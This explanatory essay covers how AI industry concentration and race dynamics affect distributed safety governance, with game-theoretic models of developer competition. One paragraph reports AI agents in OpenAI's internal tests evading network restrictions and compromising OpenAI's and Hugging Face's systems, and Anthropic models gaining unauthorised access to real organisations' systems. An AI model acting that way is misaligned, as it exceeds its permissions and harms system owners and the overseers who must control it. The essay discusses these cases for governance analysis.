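# How the structure of the AI industry affects whether safety can be governed by many separate actors

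## What distributed safety governance is, and who builds frontier AI

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Distributed safety governance is an arrangement in which many separate actors are each responsible for part of AI safety and no single body commands them all. The actors include the developers and their boards, outside evaluators who test the models, businesses that use the models, standards bodies, courts and several governments. Whether such an arrangement can last depends partly on these actors and partly on the structure of the industry: how many developers there are, how closely matched they are, and who supplies and owns them.

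Scholars of government call a structure like this polycentric. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes several centres of authority working at different scales with overlapping jurisdictions, an idea it takes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) specifies who is responsible for what. Developers are responsible for training, safety testing and documentation, and organisations that deploy a model are responsible for monitoring it locally. Regulators and courts are responsible for standards, liability and enforcement, while the public supplies criticism and political pressure.

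The case for distributed governance is mostly that it handles errors well. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argued that a network of separate bodies has redundancy, so a failure at one point doesn't stop the rest, and that several bodies trying different approaches amount to a natural experiment. Their model is the internet, which runs on protocols from a loose collection of organisations and has no central governing body. They also admit that engineers had to retrofit the internet for security and privacy. Having to retrofit protections is probably a bigger problem for frontier AI than for the internet, since retrofitting only works if people can recover from the first bad failure.

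### What it is easily confused with

Governance is centralised when one regulator or one project commands everything. Kerry and colleagues note that UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have both called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Distributed governance can include strong regulators and binding laws, as long as no single body directs all the others.

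Distributed governance differs from self-regulation with no outside check, but the present arrangement is uncomfortably close to the latter. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework, a document on how the company plans to manage risk as its models improve, in 2025. Most risk management remains voluntary, according to the report, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) separates the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and finds nothing that connects them. Companies build and decide, evaluators can inspect and warn, and governments can regulate only within their borders, so no company that slows its own development can make the others do the same.

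Responsibility can also be split among so many actors that none of them takes it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence on who experts think should be responsible. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study had 272 participants from 37 countries, 214 of whom finished all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, experts who knew the area rated how responsible seven kinds of actor are for addressing it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Developers of general-purpose AI got median ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly every risk, and governments, regulators and standards bodies got the same on most. Members of the public affected by AI got 2 to 3, although the experts judged them, along with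 users, the most vulnerable to harm.

The panel considered two groups more responsible than the rest. Saeri and colleagues add a warning of their own, which the experts never rated, that when many actors share a duty, each may leave it to the others. They call this an accountability sink. They particularly worry that the two main groups will weaken together. Competition puts developers who take precautions at a disadvantage, which tempts developers to press governments for looser rules, and then neither group makes up for the other.

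The study is limited because some panellists nominated themselves and 79 percent came from Europe or North America. The rating also combined whether an actor should act, whether it could, and how much it contributes to the harm, so a 5 for governments might mean that experts trust them to act or only that experts wish they would.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a standard for telling a working arrangement from an accountability sink. Any claim of control should come with a named person who owns the decision, a date when the arrangement took effect, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. If no one has ever tested the stop, they would accept an admission of that, and would prefer it to a description of a process.

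### Three questions for any arrangement

Safety governance without a central authority has to meet three conditions tolerably well, because nobody can step in when one of them fails. Being careful must not put a developer at a disadvantage, others must be able to tell whether a developer is careful, and actors outside the arrangement must not be able to undo it.

A developer is careful when it spends time, computing power or revenue on safety that it could have spent on getting ahead. Some evidence suggests that this sacrifice is large. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) reports that Ramp, whose payment tools show what US businesses buy, found that customers move readily between AI providers according to performance, price and data constraints. A developer that holds back a better model for three months can expect some customers to leave. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic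 Files Its S-1* (2026) examines the prospectus that Anthropic filed before its planned stock market listing. On Mowshowitz's reading, the core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't manage this. Prospectuses routinely list ways a company might fail, so this warning doesn't prove that slowing down would be fatal.

Whether outsiders can tell what is happening inside an AI developer is partly a technical matter, and an incident at OpenAI shows how hard it can be. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, AI agents in the company's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp what it meant until an audit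 in July. If a developer can take two months to understand what is happening on its own machines, an outsider with less access will usually do worse. However, OpenAI's disclosure of the incident prompted Anthropic to search roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests, where it found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. People who favour many separate actors have this sort of benefit in mind.

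The people who can undo the arrangement are those who never joined it, such as a developer in another country, a new company, or anyone with a copy of a capable model and the skill to remove its safeguards. Even if three companies verified one another perfectly and lost nothing by being cautious, they could still achieve little if a fourth released what they were holding back.

### Concentration of what?

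People who discuss the structure of the AI industry often misunderstand each other because "concentrated" can mean several things. An online essay, *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”*, separates three meanings. Concentration of development is the degree to which a few organisations produce the most advanced models. Concentration of services is the degree to which a few companies run models for everyone else. Concentration of control is about who decides what AI systems do, which could range from one government to billions of individual users. Very few organisations could develop the most advanced models while control stays widely spread, and according to the essay, this is roughly the current situation.

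A commenter objected that the three form a chain, because whoever holds the models and the machines can cut everyone else off, so users keep control only as long as the owners permit it. The author replied that Amazon could in theory seize the servers it rents out, but it depends on the rent, and contracts and law discourage it from breaking its word.

The reply is right to the extent that the developer needs customers, and companies with very large bills need them badly. A developer that came to value its computing power more for its own research than for sale would need them less, and the commenter's argument would then be the stronger one. All three meanings therefore matter for safety, but from here on "concentration" without a qualifier means concentration of development.

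### Measuring it, and what the measure leaves out

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's market share in percent. A monopoly scores 100 squared, or 10,000. Three firms with a third of the market each contribute about 1,111, for a total of 3,333. Five firms with shares of 30, 30, 20, 10 and 10 percent score 900 + 900 + 400 + 100 + 100, or 2,400. Squaring gives large firms disproportionate weight. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it, which is a little over four for the five-firm market. US competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so both the three-firm and five-firm markets qualify.

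Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to each layer of the AI supply chain, using data as of July 2026. The values in the last column below are calculated by division.

| Layer | Leading share | Index | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
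| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |

Concentration rises steeply toward the physical inputs. The models themselves look like a fairly open market, but that depends on the measure. The figure for models comes from OpenRouter, a single platform that passes users' requests on to different providers, and Akimitsu says clearly that it is not a census. Counting the models that each organisation releases gives a concentration score of only about 490 for 2025. Ramp's figures for US business customers suggest a more concentrated market. Begeek reports that Anthropic had 41 percent and OpenAI 39 percent in May 2026, and the squares of those two numbers alone add up to 3,202. That sum assumes each customer counts once, which may not hold if many businesses pay both companies. Revenue gives yet another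 ranking. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* reports that Anthropic took in more than any competitor in July 2026, on lower volume and at higher prices.

Frontier AI has many developers, but in effect they come from two countries. The concentration index for developers' nationality rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, according to Akimitsu, though the 2026 figure rests on only 23 models from a partial year.

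None of these versions of the index measures the lead, which is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next, usually given in months. Suppose again that three firms have a third of the market each. The index is 3,333 whether they are a week apart or one of them is eighteen months ahead. In a race, the gap probably matters more than the shares do. A developer that is eighteen months ahead can spend six months on testing and still finish first, while one that is a week ahead would fall behind if it spent two weeks on testing.

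Chinese developers rank higher by use than by capability. Their open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, drew about 66 percent of the activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, against 33 percent for US developers. Yet the best of those models are some months behind the best American ones. A cheap model that is good enough gets a lot of use, so share of use is a poor guide to who will reach the next dangerous capability first.

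### The developers in December 2026

The strongest publicly available models come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose AI division is Google DeepMind. They compete with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which owns the AI developer xAI, and with Microsoft, which published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic commercially ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX in June but said the lead could be short-lived.

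The Chinese developers are some months behind and release mostly open-weight models, which raise problems of their own for any safety agreement. In 2025 Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in the sample that Akimitsu used, and American organisations released 68. The definition of "frontier" in that sample is evidently broad. Far fewer companies could produce the world's most capable model in a given month, and their number is more useful for the hardest safety questions.

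### Why there are so few

*Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) describes the economies of scale in building these models. A developer pays a large fixed cost to train a model before selling anything, then little to serve each additional customer. If F is the fixed cost, c the cost of serving one more unit and q the number of units sold, the average cost per unit is F/q + c, which falls as q grows. Suppose training costs $1 billion and serving each unit costs $1. A developer that sells a billion units has an average cost of $2, while a rival with the same costs that sells 100 million has an average cost of $11.

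Vipra and Korinek add that one model can serve many uses more cheaply than several specialised models from different companies. Early entrants keep their advantage if they continue to invest. Data, computing power and skilled researchers are scarce, and intellectual property can shut newcomers out. Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than two, while competition behind the frontier would be intense. They also thought a concentrated market might take better account of safety risks. Some people favour deliberately limiting the number of developers for this reason.

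Three years later, no company has a monopoly. OpenAI was the clear leader in mid-2023, but at least three companies are now close together at the top. *Concentrating Intelligence*, a later paper by the same two economists, describes fierce competition among the leading companies and treats greater concentration as a future possibility. One reason for the competition is probably that customers can switch easily. Another is that very rich companies chose to fund several contenders at once.

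The list of contenders stays short because competing costs so much. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing power in the second quarter of 2026 alone, against revenue of $11.6 billion, according to the prospectus cited in Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. OpenAI had costs of $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter that relies on a leaked financial statement verified by the Financial Times. These totals combine training with the cost of serving customers, so they can't confirm the 2023 paper's assumption that fixed costs dominate. They do show that a newcomer needs backers who can keep funding it through a loss of perhaps $20 billion in a year. Anthropic has raised $141 billion so far, by Mowshowitz's count.

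Money isn't enough either, because the hardware is scarce. By Akimitsu's figures, Nvidia supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models. One company packages most of the chips, and three make all the high-bandwidth memory. Developers respond by reserving computing capacity years ahead, some of it until the 2030s, and newcomers can't rent what is already reserved. Forlini puts Anthropic's commitments for future computing and infrastructure at $542 billion to $567 billion as of the October prospectus, while Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion.

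### Rivals with the same suppliers and owners

Anthropic buys most of its computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three build competing AI products, own part of Anthropic, and buy its models. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that these suppliers might put their own needs first and learn about its business from its orders. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. SpaceX, another direct rival, has agreed to rent Anthropic up to $120.5 billion of computing power through 2029.

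Anthropic also depends on the cloud companies for sales. Their online marketplaces brought in 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). OpenAI is in a similar position with Microsoft, an investor that received close to half of that $34 billion in costs.

Nvidia's investments connect nearly all the companies building frontier AI. It spent $58.1 billion on other companies' stock in the nine months to 25 October 2026, almost twelve times as much as a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). It has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Its stake in OpenAI is worth $30 billion, down from a planned $100 billion, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). Axios expects most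 large institutional investors to end up owning, in effect, a bit of every big AI company.

Frontier AI companies share some owners, which softens their rivalry over who comes first but leaves the pressure for speed in place. An investor with shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic gains little when one takes customers from the other, and a catastrophe at either would hurt it. But the shared owners mostly sell computing power or have bet on companies that do, so they benefit when AI companies spend more. Nvidia can be indifferent about who wins, but not about how much everyone spends. An analyst whom Osmonbekov quotes describes it as "double exposed", since a slowdown would cut its chip sales and the value of its shares at the same time.

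The contracts have a similar effect. Anthropic owes the $276 billion to its three cloud suppliers whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as they deliver it. A developer that pauses training therefore keeps paying for the idle machines, unless it can use them to serve paying customers. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Amazon, by contrast, has capped its stake at 12 percent, which limits how much say it can gain over a company it also competes with.

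These suppliers can deny a developer the machines it needs. Evaluators lack this power, and governments have it only within their borders. Nobody has given the suppliers the job of using it for safety. The experts in the Delphi study assigned infrastructure providers comparatively little responsibility and rated them among the actors least vulnerable to harm from AI, so the companies best placed to slow every developer at once have weak reasons of their own to do it.

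## How the number of competitors changes the incentive to be careful

Being careful may put a developer at a greater disadvantage when more developers are competing. Economists and game theorists have mostly studied this with formal models, because nobody can rerun the AI industry with different numbers of companies. In most of these models, developers take less care when they have more competitors. The reasons differ between models, though, and suggest different remedies.

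### A race between n teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which includes talent, money and anything else that makes it faster, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. That team's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

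Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the others. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while for a team with e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity can be purely commercial, since a company that would go bankrupt if it came second has an e close to 1.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. How careful can the leader afford to be? Say it chooses safety s. The runner-up can overtake only by making up the gap with fewer precautions, which means cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then have a successful AI of its own with probability of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth 1 − e to the runner-up. Overtaking doesn't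 pay as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, the lead divided by the enmity, or 1 if the lead is bigger than the enmity. This is the highest level that gives the runner-up no reason to cut corners. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the enmity were 0.5, the leader would choose a safety of 0.4.

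The number of teams affects that result only through the gap between the best two teams, which tends to be smaller when there are more teams. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The n capabilities cut that interval into n + 1 pieces of equal average length, so the average gap between the top two is 1/(n + 1). With e = 1, the leader's average safety is also 1/(n + 1), and the risk of disaster is n/(n + 1), which is 2/3 with two teams and 5/6 with five. Armstrong and colleagues have a more general formula, with μ as the highest possible capability, and it gives the same numbers when μ and e both equal 1.

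The table below applies their formulas with μ = 1.

| Teams | Risk, e = 1, all capabilities known | Risk, e = 0.5, all capabilities known | Risk, e = 1, no capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 53% | 67% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% | 80% |
| 10 | 91% | 82% | 90% |

Each extra team adds less risk than the one before. When teams know one another's capabilities and enmity is 1, the third team adds about 8 percentage points and a sixth would add about 2. Enmity matters roughly as much as the number of teams. Five teams with an enmity of 0.5 are about as dangerous as two with an enmity of 1.

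Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used the same model to study a way of lowering enmity. Under a windfall clause, developers promise to give away a large share of any enormous profits from AI. If the winner gives away half, and the losers value those donations as highly as winning, the effective enmity falls by half. The promise takes effect only if everyone signs, and they found that developers gain most from signing when the race is most dangerous. They also recognise that a company rich and powerful enough to owe the money might be able to avoid paying it.

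### When knowing less is safer

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes their race more dangerous. The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each of the n teams then has a 1 in n chance of winning. A small cut in safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning, but it also makes a disaster slightly more likely if that team wins. These effects balance at a safety of μ/(en). Adding teams still lowers safety, because each team is less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about causing a disaster by winning.

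Extra teams generally raise the risk, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. When μ and the enmity e are both 1, the risk is the same as when every team knows all the teams' capabilities. But when μ is large, meaning skill matters much more than corner-cutting, extra teams lower the risk. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. By the paper's formulas, with an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two once μ passes about 3.8. The risk at that point is only about 5 percent with either number of teams, so extra teams help only in races that were already fairly safe.

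The information in the model is about who is ahead, so this is not an argument against letting outsiders inspect developers. A company has a reason to hurry if it learns that its rival is two weeks behind, but it may not if it learns that the rival has finished its safety tests.

### A race with a calendar

Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race has no dates, so it can't show how long a calmer race would take. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, adds them. In Gan's model, developers divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Each developer chooses a fixed share for capability research, while safety research stays at 5 percent. The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that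 surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, F, runs from 0 to 1 between those two points.

The hazard, λ, is the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs if it hasn't occurred already:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

h(F) is the danger of having a model of capability F in use, and it accumulates every month. k(F) × dF/dt is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows, so it grows with the speed of progress. S is accumulated safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. The e in this formula is the constant 2.718, not enmity. With Gan's numbers, a year of safety research adds 1.03 to S and so multiplies the hazard at every later stage by 0.36. If H is the total hazard over the whole takeoff period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.39 corresponds to 75 percent.

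Slowing down therefore means that developers know more about safety when they reach each level of capability, but also that they spend more months exposed to the danger at each level. Gan defines the value of a month as the net amount by which one more month of delay reduces H. Developers keep slowing down until the value of a month falls to some minimum, which Gan calls a hurdle.

Under a common rule, which binds every developer to the same requirement, the hurdle for waiting is low. One of the developers wins the prize however fast they go, so waiting only delays the prize. Gan puts the loss from that delay at 0.25 percent a month, the discount rate r.

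Two things raise the hurdle when each developer decides for itself. One is the hazard externality, the catastrophe risk that one developer's speed imposes on others. With N equal developers, each counts only 1/N of the hazard it adds but gets the whole benefit of finishing sooner. This raises the hurdle from r to Nr, or from 0.25 to 0.75 percent a month with three developers.

The other is the contest, the competition for a prize, such as commercial leadership, that goes mostly to whoever arrives first. In Gan's version, each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much arriving early matters. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by 2.5. A developer a year ahead of two level rivals would win 55 percent of the time rather than a third of the time. The prize makes up a fraction π of what the industry is worth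 at the end, which Gan assumes to be half. The full hurdle for a racing developer is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

and with three developers that comes to 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. This is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

| Three developers | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
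| Contest only, no hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only, no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

All of these numbers are Gan's except the 37 months, which follows from the paper's formula for arrival dates.

### What Gan assumed and what Gan derived

The figures for racing are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with the group's judgement that a strict safety regime would cut the probability to 40 percent. Gan then assumed that racing developers put half of their computing power into capability research, and chose κ so that the model would reproduce that share. Gan therefore takes as given a race that lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending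 badly, and uses the model to calculate how much slower and safer the same developers would be under a common rule. Gan describes the inputs as a scenario rather than an estimate.

The 69 months should not be taken literally, because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever developers do. That is why developers under the common rule still finish even though they almost stop doing capability research. Over 69 months, computing power would grow roughly 2,900 times, and investors are unlikely to fund that much hardware for companies whose products have nearly stopped improving. The version with a delay of at most twelve months is easier to imagine, but it still leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

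The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on whether you remove the contest or the hazard externality first. If you remove the contest first, the probability of catastrophe drops from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. If you remove the hazard externality first, the probability drops to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the common rule's reduction. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent.

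The order matters so much because the two causes multiply each other's effects. A developer that bears only a third of the harm it causes acts as if every reason to hurry, including the prize, were three times as strong. Removing either cause eliminates most of the race. A government could therefore work on whichever is easier to change, for example by making developers pay for the harm they cause or by making first place less valuable.

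The split also depends on how dangerous AI is. When Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest's share falls to 69 percent if the contest is removed first and 20 percent if it is removed second, for an average of 44 percent. The common rule still helps, but it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

### Adding developers to Gan's race

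As the number of developers grows, each one's incentive to be careful weakens for two reasons. Each developer takes into account a smaller fraction of the harm it causes, and it has more rivals to take the prize from.

| Developers | Hurdle per month | Capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
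| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

A third developer raises the share that each developer spends on capability research by 22 percentage points, and a fourth raises it by 6. A fifth has no effect because each of the four already spends 95 percent, and Gan reserves the other 5 percent for safety.

In these calculations, a newcomer brings its own computing power, but the industry's total hazard at any given research share stays the same, and each of the N developers contributes 1/N of it. Gan assumes this to isolate the change in incentives. In reality, four companies training dangerous models probably create more chances for an accident than two.

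Gan therefore also tries the opposite assumption, that each developer poses a fixed amount of danger. As the field grows, the prize becomes a smaller part of what each developer competes for, and competitive pressure is strongest with three developers and weakens after that. Individual developers may then slow down when a new one joins. Gan calculates that the total risk still rises with each added developer from one to five, because there are more sources of danger, but hasn't proved this in general.

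### What one careful developer achieves

The most important case for voluntary restraint is one developer slowing down while the others do as they like. Gan analyzes this case for three developers.

| Research share of the careful developer | How its two rivals respond | Catastrophe probability | If the same share bound all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
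| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The rivals slow down a little from their original 50 percent. But a developer that gives up nearly all its capability research, and with it most of its chance at the prize, produces only 27 percent of the safety that a common rule would bring. A joint promise to slow down would not hold in this model either, because each developer would gain by speeding up again.

According to Gan, when one of N developers slows down slightly, its rivals' response depends on the size of the prize relative to what a developer is worth without it. They also slow down if that ratio is greater than N(N − 2), and speed up if it is smaller. With two developers the threshold is zero, so the other one always slows down. The threshold rises to 3 with three developers, 8 with four and 15 with five. A developer whose only rival slows down is close to winning and can relax, but if it has four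 rivals and one slows down, its chances improve just enough to make extra effort worthwhile. A larger field therefore makes one developer's restraint less likely to make others slow down, as well as less effective.

Making every developer spend more on safety helps, but racing offsets part of the gain. If a rule raised the share spent on safety from 5 to 25 percent without restricting speed, the racing developers would put all the rest into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1 percent. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that covers safety controls and audits but not speed.

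### Where the calibration breaks down

If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, no value of κ makes developers choose to spend half of their computing power on capability research. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, but argues that the researchers weren't asked to assume a full-speed takeoff, which should make a catastrophe more likely. That is reasonable, but someone who thinks the danger is about 10 percent even at full speed can't use the paper's split between the two causes, because at that level developers would spend more than half on capability research even with no prize to win.

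The fit also fails when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. This is a bigger problem, because the AI Futures Project's own median forecasts for the period range from 9 to 18 months. A shorter takeoff has the same total danger in fewer months, so developers avoid more risk for each month they cut. If κ stays at 0.075 and the takeoff shortens to 9 months, developers still race, but as fast as they can rather than at the speed Gan assumed. They finish in 7 months and face a 77 percent chance of catastrophe.

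All of this assumes that more time leads to more safety. If safety research taught developers nothing, a delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. The more people doubt that safety research can make much progress before the dangerous models exist, the more they should doubt the 5.8 percent.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

Chips are scarce, so a new company may have to take its computing power from the others. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this case. Companies divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely if they do. When more companies share the same total, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

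They also find a critical number of companies, above which companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Below that number, a company can expect to gain from achieving AGI. An invented example shows how racing at an expected loss can be rational. Suppose a company gains 10 if it wins without a catastrophe and loses 30 in a catastrophe, which has a 40 percent chance of happening whoever wins. The winner can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30, or −6. A company that stays out while another wins can expect −12, because the catastrophe would hit it too, so racing is better. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the economists work, notes in its account of the paper that this could explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while investing billions in the technology.

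Giving each company more resources always brings AGI closer, but its effect on safety reverses at a critical number of competitors. Below that number, companies with more resources can put more into safety, so limiting computing power could reduce safety.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about what happens when one company becomes cautious first. In their model, a company that credibly commits to caution can lead its competitors to slow down too, and everyone may end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only part of the way at most, and may speed up instead. The models differ in what a company gains when a rival holds back, and there is little evidence about which is closer to the real industry.

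### Copying the winner

All of these results assume that companies calculate their best move. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption and uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing better. Safe teams take precautions that reduce their payoff, and they advance at speed 1. Unsafe teams skip the precautions and advance at a higher speed, s, but with probability p they suffer a setback and lose everything they have earned.

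When the final prize is close and large, everyone is better off if all teams are safe, provided that p is greater than 1 − 1/s. This threshold is the same for any number of teams. But safe behaviour spreads through the population only if p is greater than

1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

Han and colleagues call the range between the two thresholds the dilemma zone. In this range, the teams would all do better by being safe, yet they learn to be unsafe. If cutting corners makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the zone runs from p = 0.33 to 0.78 for two teams and from 0.33 to 0.94 for five. With five teams, even a 90 percent chance of ruin isn't enough for them to learn to be safe. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one reckless team, and if that team avoids a setback, it wins and the others copy it.

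The harm in this model falls only on the reckless team, so there is no hazard externality, yet adding competitors still makes things worse. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which the disaster hurts everyone, and the results for a short race barely changed. In a long race, where steady income matters more than a distant prize, safe teams usually win without help. When the risk is low, teams in a long race can instead be more careful than is good for them.

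### What the conclusion depends on

The agreement among these models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share several assumptions. One is that safety slows a developer down. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) specifies that spending on safety must add less speed than the same money would add elsewhere, though it may add some. Much safety work probably fits this assumption, but some doesn't. For example, making a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product, so competition would encourage that work.

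The incentive to rush depends partly on how much a developer gains by coming first. Customers who switch easily can also switch back, so a developer that falls behind after a short delay may recover its revenue with its next model. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a strong first-mover advantage leads companies to release AI too early, but that companies may also wait too long to release it so they can learn from a rival's experience.

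The models also treat developers as near equals. In Gan's model they are identical, and Armstrong and colleagues draw every team's capability from the same range. A new company eighteen months behind the leader would hardly change the leader's incentives in either model. Those incentives depend on the number of developers close to the front, currently about three.

Finally, the developers in these models mostly make one choice and stick to it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes this point about the models of Armstrong and colleagues and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and it also applies to Gan's fixed research shares. Real companies watch one another and adjust. When Fudenberg and Koh let two companies do that, restraint can sustain itself if the danger is high enough. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), companies that see immediately when a rival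 stops for good will not push the technology past a certain point, and this holds for any number of companies. Each company that stops knows that the others will see it and have less reason to continue, and the last one left also prefers to stop.

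## When rivals can slow down together without an enforcer

Companies that watch one another might slow down together without an enforcer. This depends on what each would do if it were sure its rivals were holding back. If a company would race anyway, it can't be trusted to keep a promise to slow down unless breaking it has consequences. If each company would hold back too, they mainly need to convince one another that they are doing so.

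### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

In a prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by racing whatever its rival does. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, a company does best by holding back if its rival holds back and by racing if its rival races. The two games can differ in a single payoff. The table shows a company's payoff in each case.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
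|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival holds back | 5 | 2 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. In the assurance game, they may both race or both hold back, depending on what they expect of each other. If a company thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 3q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so it holds back when q is at least 0.5.

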